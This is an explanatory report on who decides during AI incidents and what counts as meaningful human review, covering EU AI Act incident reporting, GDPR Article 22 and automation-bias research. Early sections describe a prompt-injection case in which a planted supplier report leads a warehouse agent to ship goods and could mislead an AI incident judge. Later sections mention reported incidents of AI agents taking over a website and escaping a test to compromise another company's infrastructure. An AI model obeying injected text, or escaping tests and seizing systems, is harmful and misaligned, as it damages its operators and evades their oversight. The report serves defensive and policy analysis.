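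| Decision | CoSAI's framework | Japanese approach book |
|---|---|---|
| What may software do by itself? | Person, in advance | Person, presumably, in advance |
| Is the text an attack? | Software first, then a person | Software |
| Should the shipment stop? | Software | Software |
| Should the whole model go offline? | Person (the incident commander) | Software, which aims for something smaller |
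| May the agent ship again? | Person (leaders approve key stages) | Software, in the planned closed loop |
| What should change afterwards? | Person (a review by several teams) | Software updates its own records and responses |
| Should the company use the agent more or less? | Person, as part of its general management | Person (the managers) |

The two approaches treat stopping the shipment the same way, although one is a plan for security teams and the other a vision of largely automatic operations. They differ on most of what comes after. The sample playbook ends with the log entry and has no step for returning the agent to service, so that decision falls under CoSAI's general guidance on recovery.

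### Automatic containment, human restoration

A middle course would let software contain the problem immediately, within limits set by people, but leave the decision to restore the agent's access to a person. This seems right for the warehouse, mainly because blocking a legitimate order at 2:01 only delays the goods until morning, while restoring the agent's access too early can let the same report, or a copy of it, trigger a second shipment.

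The company also has less time to stop the truck (39 minutes) than to decide what happens next (several hours). During those hours a person can find out things that aren't in any log, for instance by phoning the supplier to ask whether it sent the report.

The NIST guide is compatible with this arrangement, since it suggests some automatic containment and recommends checks before a system returns to use. The first half of the arrangement also fits the Japanese proposal, because people can decide on its register of predefined measures before an incident. The institute would have to drop automatic recovery for powers such as shipping. It would also need to specify whether a person must approve new measures before they enter the register, since its description doesn't say.

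But an Incident Judge may not be the best choice for the first step. To find the cause, it has to read the agent's logs, which contain the attacker's text. The text that led the agent to ship the goods might also lead the Judge to classify the order as genuine. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools for investigating incidents, and suggests running these tools in isolated environments. A simple rule that blocks every order outside the approved plan doesn't interpret the report, so the report's wording can't change what the rule blocks. The Judge would be more useful a few minutes later, when the company wants to know what else the agent did after reading the report.

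The plain rule would also block real emergency orders. If the warehouse supplies hospitals, an order outside the plan could be the most urgent one of the night, and wrongly blocking it might hurt somebody. As with the insulin pump, stopping isn't always safe. An attacker could also keep the warehouse closed by planting suspicious text every evening to trigger automatic containment. The institute's preference for the smallest possible measure helps here. If the software blocks only the unplanned order and the planned trucks still leave, a false alarm does much less harm and the attacker gains very little. For hospital orders, the company could keep someone on duty who can release a blocked shipment within minutes.

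Fast containment can also destroy evidence. CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies first, including copies of the model and its databases, which could easily take longer than the truck takes to leave. But it also lists resetting an AI system's memory as a containment measure, and that could erase the best record of what happened. The software should therefore first freeze the agent's powers and leave its memory intact, which it can do by cutting off the agent's access to the shipping system.

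Restoration is also difficult because the person in charge may have to decide before anyone knows the cause. The manufacturer has trucks waiting by eight in the morning, while the investigation could take weeks. CoSAI recommends a gradual, verified return. The manufacturer might let the agent plan on the first day, then let it ship with an employee confirming each order, and allow automatic shipments only when the investigators have explained the incident and tested the repair. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, with examples from a few hours to permanent. When a temporary block expires, a person should decide whether to restore the agent's access, preferably someone who isn't also handling other alerts.

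Some systems need less caution than this. In the institute's third scenario, an attacker changes a call centre's list of frequently asked questions so that its chatbot promises free returns to everyone. The system detects the change and switches to a backup copy. If it later switches back to a version that matches the last one an employee approved, waiting for human review adds very little, because the employee has already checked those answers. The warehouse agent, however, has no approved version to return to until somebody finds out why it obeyed the report.

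## What the law asks people to do after a serious incident

The manufacturer can decide who restores its warehouse agent. But when certain AI systems cause serious harm in the EU, the company behind the system will also have to investigate and report to an authority. Article 73 of the AI Act imposes this duty, and the European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The article regulates the investigation and the report but leaves internal review largely to the company.

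Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes the warehouse agent but includes the CV-ranking tool. Suppose the recruiter finds that applicants with a gap in their work history keep landing near the bottom because the tool treats every gap as a weakness. Most of the gaps are women's parental leave, and several well-qualified women have missed out on interviews as a result. The software company that sells the tool is the provider, and the employer is the deployer.

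### When the duty starts

Formally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives this as the Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX.

But the duty applies only to "high-risk AI systems", and lawmakers have postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Providers therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until those rules apply (December 2027 for recruitment, August 2028 for AI in regulated products). The exemption for older systems also seems to cover reporting, so the provider of an older CV tool may never have to report an incident.

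The European Commission had to issue non-binding guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version had still not been published in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and does not appear to have come out by early December.

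### Is the incident serious?

Under the Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- (a) a person's death or serious harm to their health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
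- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

A misclassification, a drop in accuracy or an hour of downtime doesn't require a report unless it has one of these results. Under the draft guidance, harm to health can be serious if the person has to go to hospital, for example, and damage to property should in any case exceed 5% of its purchase price.

The CV tool falls under (c), which is the hardest to judge because it doesn't contain the word "serious". The Commission would limit (c) to breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale", and gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. One woman with an unfairly low score would probably not be enough and several hundred probably would, but the draft doesn't set a number, so the provider has to judge the cases in between.

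The Commission wants this limit because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. That is sensible, but the Act itself has no such limit, so a court could read (c) more broadly. DLA Piper (2025) reports wide industry criticism of undefined and vague terms in the definition, and *AI Act Incident Notification* raises the question of how anyone can assess the threshold uniformly.

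For some systems, providers only have to report incidents covered by (c). If AESIA's insulin pump injured a patient, the provider wouldn't report the injury under Article 73, because medical devices have their own reporting rules. The Commission applies the same limit to AI in electricity and water supply, where other EU laws already require reports of major disruptions.

### Did the system cause the harm?

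The provider needs only a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the harm, not proof. The test in the draft is whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the incident or malfunction.

The provider of the CV tool could rank the same 400 applications again without counting career gaps. If nine women move into the top 20, and the recruiter invited people only from the top 20, some of those women very likely missed an interview because of the tool.

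An AI system can count as a cause of harm even if a person made a decision between its output and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, which leads a physician to make the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The Commission treats the system as an indirect cause. The provider of a recruitment system therefore can't avoid reporting an incident just by pointing out that a recruiter chose whom to invite.

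The provider might still try to blame the recruiter, since the draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". This argument looks weak if the recruiter simply trusted the ranking, because Article 14 names automation bias and the provider can hardly call that error unexpected.

The test works less well when several systems contribute to the harm. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming one system, one failure and a simple chain of cause and effect. If one AI system summarises the CVs and another ranks the summaries, each provider may find that its own product worked as intended.

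### How long the provider has

The provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries
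- 10 days if somebody has died
- 15 days in all other cases

If the provider doesn't yet know enough, it can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

Neither Article 73 nor the draft defines "becomes aware". The 15-day limit makes more sense if it runs from when the provider knows about the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system, rather than from when it has established that the system caused the harm. A provider might argue for the later date because causation is part of the definition of a serious incident. But it must report immediately once it has established causation, so the 15-day limit would have no effect.

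It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. When the Commission explains the 15-day limit, it mentions only the provider, but for critical infrastructure it also mentions the deployer. A cautious provider would count from the day the deployer knew of the incident.

### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate without delay. The investigation must include a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

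The Commission reads this restriction broadly, as covering changes including software updates, new settings, overwritten training data and edited log files. If the provider's engineers removed the career-gap penalty overnight, they would stop the discrimination but might make it harder to find out how it arose.

The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. It can keep an exact copy of the old version, send the notice and then make the change. The employer can stop using the tool at once, since this doesn't change the software or the logs.

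### From the first alert to the final report

Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

The timeline below applies these rules to invented events involving the CV tool. The provider first sold the tool in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply.

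| Date in 2028 | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | The recruiter notices the pattern and tells the HR director | None, but the 15 days might already be running |
| Wednesday 8 March | The HR director concludes that the tool has probably discriminated against women and suspends it | The employer is now aware of the incident |
| Thursday 9 March | The employer informs the provider, then the authority | Immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours |
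| Thursday 16 March | The provider's test shows that a causal link is likely, and the provider sends an initial report | Immediately after this finding |
| Monday 20 March | The provider saves a copy of the tool, informs the authority of the planned change and starts work on it | Notice before any change that could affect the evidence |
| Thursday 23 March | The authority has taken appropriate measures | Within seven days of the report |
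| Friday 28 April | The provider sends the complete report | No deadline |

The latest date for the initial report would be 21, 23 or 24 March, depending on whether the 15 days start with the recruiter, the HR director or the provider. The difference doesn't matter here, because the provider established a likely link on 16 March and had to report then.

If employers in several EU countries used the same tool, the discrimination might be a widespread infringement, which has a much shorter reporting limit of two days. Counting from 8 March, the provider would have to report by 10 March, one day after the employer's message arrived. It could send only an incomplete report by then.

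The provider might also fail to answer. After 24 hours without a reply, the Commission would treat the provider as unreachable, and the provider's duties would pass to the employer, adapted as necessary. The employer could write a report from the applications and scores it has, but it could hardly investigate a model it can't access.

A provider that also developed the general-purpose model behind the tool would report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The Digital Omnibus introduced this rule.

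### Who has to make these judgements?

People had to make at least three difficult judgements between 6 and 16 March: whether the discrimination was serious, whether the tool caused it, and whether to suspend the tool. Article 73 assigns its duties only to "the provider" and "the deployer", which are usually organisations. It doesn't require a named person, a particular qualification or a second opinion. Article 26 doesn't reserve the decision to suspend or report for the people who oversee the system.

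Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, requires the provider to have procedures for reporting serious incidents and an accountability framework for managers and other staff. Somebody must therefore be responsible, but the provider chooses who. It could appoint an experienced safety engineer, or a sales manager who has an interest in defending the tool because they promised customers it was fair.

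This freedom matters most when the company decides not to report. A report goes to an authority, which can ask questions and, under the draft, expect answers within 24 hours. If the sales manager decides that the discrimination wasn't on a large enough scale, Article 73 doesn't require anyone else to check that decision, or require a record of the reasons. The authority might still hear about the incident from the employer, but the employer only has to inform the authority if it considers the incident serious.

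### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models that many other products build on, have a separate duty under Article 55. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for these models turns this into deadlines for the companies that have signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

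- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under these rules, the CV tool's provider would have had to send an update by 13 April and couldn't have postponed the complete report indefinitely.

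The code also regulates internal review more closely than Article 73 does. Signatories must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from the Commission's digital policy department. They must also reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable (Hennis, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026), whereas Article 73 does not require companies to examine near misses.

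Even so, the company makes the first judgement about whether an incident is serious. OpenAI reported an incident in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, doubts that this met the legal definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Yet a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

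Legal scholars have also had to work out after the fact whether a report was due. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and compromised part of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also argue that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. To make borderline reports easier, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

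### A US comparison

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law has a 72-hour limit, which FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes as stricter than the EU's rules, although the EU's two-day limit is shorter. An SB 53 report must explain why the incident qualifies, so somebody at the company must put that judgement in writing. Large developers must also publish how they identify and respond to such incidents, but they can choose who decides.

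## When a review counts as meaningful

A developer that reports an incident under SB 53 can choose who judges it. The rules are stricter when a company automates decisions about individuals. In the EU, the UK and California, a company's duties can depend on whether a person actually took part in the decision or only approved the system's output, which is often called rubber-stamping.

Suppose Marta applies to a bank for a loan of €8,000. A credit agency sends the bank a low score, and the bank's software recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer opens the case, sees the score and the recommendation, and clicks "confirm" after 20 seconds. He is trained for the job and has the authority to grant it anyway. But he didn't open Marta's payslips, which show that she moved to a much better-paid job in the spring.

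### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

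Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, a decision is still "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture, so one click by the officer would not by itself take Marta's refusal outside the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Regulators in the UK and the EU have also advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

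The loan officer has authority and competence but ignored the payslips, so the refusal was probably solely automated by the regulators' standard. The bank would then need one of the three exceptions, and it might struggle to show that deciding without a person was "necessary" when it had an officer at the screen.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already a decision

The dispute that led to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also told her that its business partners made the actual decisions, and its defence in the dispute was that it had only supplied a number.

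The Court held that the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. It reached this result in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling. In the GDPR, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability or economic situation.
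3. The score affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, OQ would have had a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because the agency wouldn't have to explain the logic behind the score and the bank generally doesn't have that information. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

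The judgment concerns the agency's scoring, which comes before a loan officer's review, and makes the agency's position depend on what lenders do with its scores. It doesn't establish how carefully the officer must review a file. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the referring court's description of lending practice. The case then went back to Germany, where the court had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*.

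This is awkward for a credit agency because the same score may be a decision at a bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but only one piece of evidence at a bank that refuses 60. The Court set no percentage, and the agency may not know either bank's refusal rate. The alternative would still have been worse for applicants, because an agency could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the final step to someone else.

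The Court returned to automated credit checks in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an Austrian customer failed one and couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract, although her credit score was good. The Court held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data. Such an explanation would help Marta notice that nobody had considered her new salary.

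EU lawmakers may loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a Digital Omnibus on data rules, which is separate from the one that postponed parts of the AI Act. The new article would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A bank could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments were still negotiating in May, when the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) set out another compromise text. The existing article applies until a new one takes effect, and a bank should check for one before designing a process around the old wording.

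### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

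The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The UK used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, with a few exceptions. It now generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

The law firm Hogan Lovells warns against confusing human involvement with human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and helps determine whether these rules apply. Intervention is a safeguard for people who have already received an automated decision. If Marta complains and a second officer reads her payslips, that is human intervention, but the original refusal was still automated.

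The law doesn't define "meaningful". The most detailed account is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator on automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can really affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
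- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The list isn't exhaustive, and it applies to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked. The human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of that involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, since the designers finished long before Marta applied.

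The draft does allow for simple rules that people set themselves. If a shop has chosen not to accept a type of card, software that rejects those cards isn't making a decision of its own. Similarly, a bank could presumably refuse every applicant under 18 without having an officer consider each one.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on hiring, the ICO applied the test to recruitment and found that many employers were failing it without realising. Most employers described their tools as decision support. In one case study, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

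The recruiter who read only the top 20 of 400 applications has the same problem. Under the UK test, the employer can either review every application properly or accept that it is making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals that the ICO cites, 37% said they already had fully automated rejections.

The ICO's criteria are not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter still expected the final guidance in the summer in *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), but the ICO's own list of planned publications, in *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026". In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027. With Parliament's approval,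 the government can also make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. The loan officer had that opportunity for 20 seconds, so his click would be enough under this test. Parliament evidently meant to require more than a person's presence from banks and employers, since it wrote a stricter test for them.

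### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making when a business uses it for a significant decision. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. The definition of human involvement quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025) requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

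All three conditions must hold. A senior manager who never looks at the file fails the second, and a well-trained assistant who studies it but can't change the result fails the third. A business that meets all three is not subject to the rules on automated decisions, including their notice duties and privacy rights, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains.

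The rules have been in force since 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The wording is a compromise. In February 2025 CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, called the draft an overreach and wanted the opt-out right to cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency simplified the definition that May. Some commenters still found it too broad, a criticism that the agency's *FSOR Appendix B* rejects.

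In the loan example, much of what the bank holds about the borrower may be outside these rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the main federal law on financial privacy. The definition matters more for employers, whose hiring decisions it also covers.

### Human review and the high-risk class

Human review can place a decision outside data protection law's rules on automated decisions. It can also help remove a whole product from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) of the AI Act.

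A system for one of the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams, is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) makes an exception if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, do preparatory work for an assessment, or detect patterns in earlier decisions. A system that detects patterns must not be meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review".

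A school might use software that compares a teacher's new marks with earlier ones and flags an unusually harsh set. The software could qualify for the exception if a colleague rereads the essays before anyone changes a mark. If the school instead raises every flagged mark by 10% without rereading the essays, the software is in effect doing the marking.

The provider makes the first assessment itself and must document it before selling the product. It has a strong financial reason to find that the product qualifies, because qualifying products avoid most of the high-risk requirements. It can write "a teacher reviews every flag" into the manual, but it won't be there to see whether teachers do so during exam week. The Act doesn't define "proper" review. An authority can overturn the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a product to avoid the rules, but it must first discover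 the misclassification.

Article 14 does not cover products outside the high-risk class, so it does not require their providers to build in the displays and controls that reviewers need. Human review may therefore justify the exemption in cases where reviewers have fewer legal guarantees of being able to do the job.

The Act closes the most obvious loophole by treating a system on the Annex III list as high-risk whenever it profiles people, however thoroughly someone checks the results. This rule covers the software that scored Marta and almost certainly the CV-ranking tool.

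### The 20-second refusal under each test

The table assumes that each law applies to Marta's case, including California's.

| Test | Result for the 20-second refusal | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, for the bank | Probably solely automated, so the bank needs an exception | The officer considers the payslips and is genuinely prepared to grant the loan |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA, for the credit agency | The score is itself a decision if the bank draws strongly on it | The bank often lends to people with low scores |
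| UK test, under the ICO's draft criteria | Solely automated, which is generally allowed with safeguards | The officer considers the payslips before the refusal, and officers do the same for every applicant |
| California's definition | No human involvement, because the officer didn't review other relevant information | The officer analyses the score together with the payslips |
| Article 6(3) of the AI Act | The scoring system is high-risk | Nothing the officer does, because the system profiles people |

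None of these tests sets a minimum review time. Twenty seconds could be enough if Marta had typed a monthly income of €40 and confirmed on the phone that this was correct. But that isn't enough time to read three payslips and compare them with a score, so here it is evidence of a poor review.

The tests can't measure willingness directly either. An officer might read every page and still never overrule the software because his manager complains about overrides. California's definition would probably treat this as human involvement, as long as he has real authority. Under the EU guidelines and the ICO's draft, there is a stronger argument that he has no actual influence, but someone would have to find out about the manager's complaints.

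### Are strict tests worth the cost?

Without strict tests, the bank could refuse thousands of people by software, pay an officer to click to confirm each refusal, and tell each applicant that a person had made the decision. Marta would get neither a proper review nor the safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO found much the same thing among employers who believed they were following the rules.

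Careful review is expensive, though. If the bank refuses 100 applications a day, spending 20 seconds on each takes about 33 minutes. Spending ten minutes on each takes almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time employees can do. These employees also need training and the power to overrule the system, so they can't be the lowest paid. According to the National Law Review, relatively senior people will probably do California's version of this work. A bank that has to pay for this may lend less, charge more, or remove the officer and openly automate its decisions.

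Open automation can be better for applicants. If the bank tells Marta that software refused her and gives her an easy way to reach an officer who will read her payslips, she is better off than with the 20-second click. The bank also spends its officers' time on people who think the software is wrong. The UK's approach has this advantage over the EU's present one, which restricts open automation. But access to an officer protects only those who complain, and someone who has just been refused may assume that complaining is pointless.

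Critics have a stronger argument when they say that a meaningful review is hard to prove. The GDPR requires the bank to be able to demonstrate its compliance, so a missing record weakens the bank's case. A log showing that an officer spent 20 seconds on a case without opening the file would be strong evidence against the bank, but ten minutes with the file open proves much less, because the officer may not have been reading it. If the bank requires a written reason for each refusal, officers under pressure may paste the same sentence into many of them.

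Companies' own accounts don't establish whether their reviews are meaningful. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. It also reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and treats this as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement. Given the ICO's findings on recruitment, the 1% figure may partly reflect businesses misclassifying their own decisions.

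A bank can get better evidence by looking at many decisions together. A log without overrides is only a reason to look closer, as it was for the insulin pump's doctors. But if officers also confirmed refusals for applicants whose payslips contradicted the score, the bank will struggle to argue that they exercised any judgement. It shouldn't set a quota of overrides, because officers could meet it by granting loans at random. It would learn more by having a second officer reassess a sample of the refused applications from the full files, without seeing the score or the first decision.

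## Whether reviewers catch errors, and in time

A second loan officer who rereads refused applications is useful only if they can tell which refusals were wrong. Most requirements for human review assume that reviewers can catch such errors. Researchers usually test this assumption by giving people advice from an AI system, making some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often people follow the wrong advice.

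### What 41 policies assumed

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion and can override the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide any of the three kinds of oversight.

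Some of the evidence comes from real use. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled a risk-scoring algorithm, but typically to detain people it had recommended for release, and they were often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same score. Frequent overrides in a log are therefore no better proof of careful review than an absence of overrides.

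There are exceptions, such as Allegheny County in the United States, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green's article also reviews other people's studies, mostly of statistical risk scores, and predates the current generation of AI systems. But one of its arguments doesn't depend on the technology. Organisations often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

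### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so these systems are a fair model of many review steps.

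On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but slightly worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, where g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same set of experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

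| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely spot fake reviews, for example, also can't tell when the AI has missed one.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. Results varied a lot between experiments,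 so neither average reliably predicts the result at a particular bank or clinic.

Most review requirements are meant more to prevent serious harm than to improve average performance. A doctor who wrongly changes five harmless insulin doses by one unit and stops one dangerous dose makes the pump less accurate on average, but the patients are much safer. An organisation should check which errors its reviewers were catching before it relies on these averages to remove them.

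### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination, one of the purposes of Article 14. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

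About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make the professionals more cautious. They were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality.

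Participants ignored much of the AI's advice but still absorbed its bias. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although following the AI more often would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion.

A reviewer who sees one pair at a time is also unlikely to notice the pattern. Choosing one man over one woman may be reasonable, and the discrimination shows only when someone adds up several hundred choices. The Joint Research Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), therefore recommends monitoring outcomes continuously, clarifying when to override, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

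The experiment was artificial, since employers don't hire accountants on the basis of a five-minute adding test, and participants in follow-up interviews questioned some of the characteristics it used. But an American experiment with a different design had a similar result. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how University of Washington researchers asked people to choose three of five candidates to interview, where four of the five were equally qualified. When simulated AI advice favoured candidates of one race, people's choices moved towards that bias.

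### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the most detailed trials, partly because researchers can write cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

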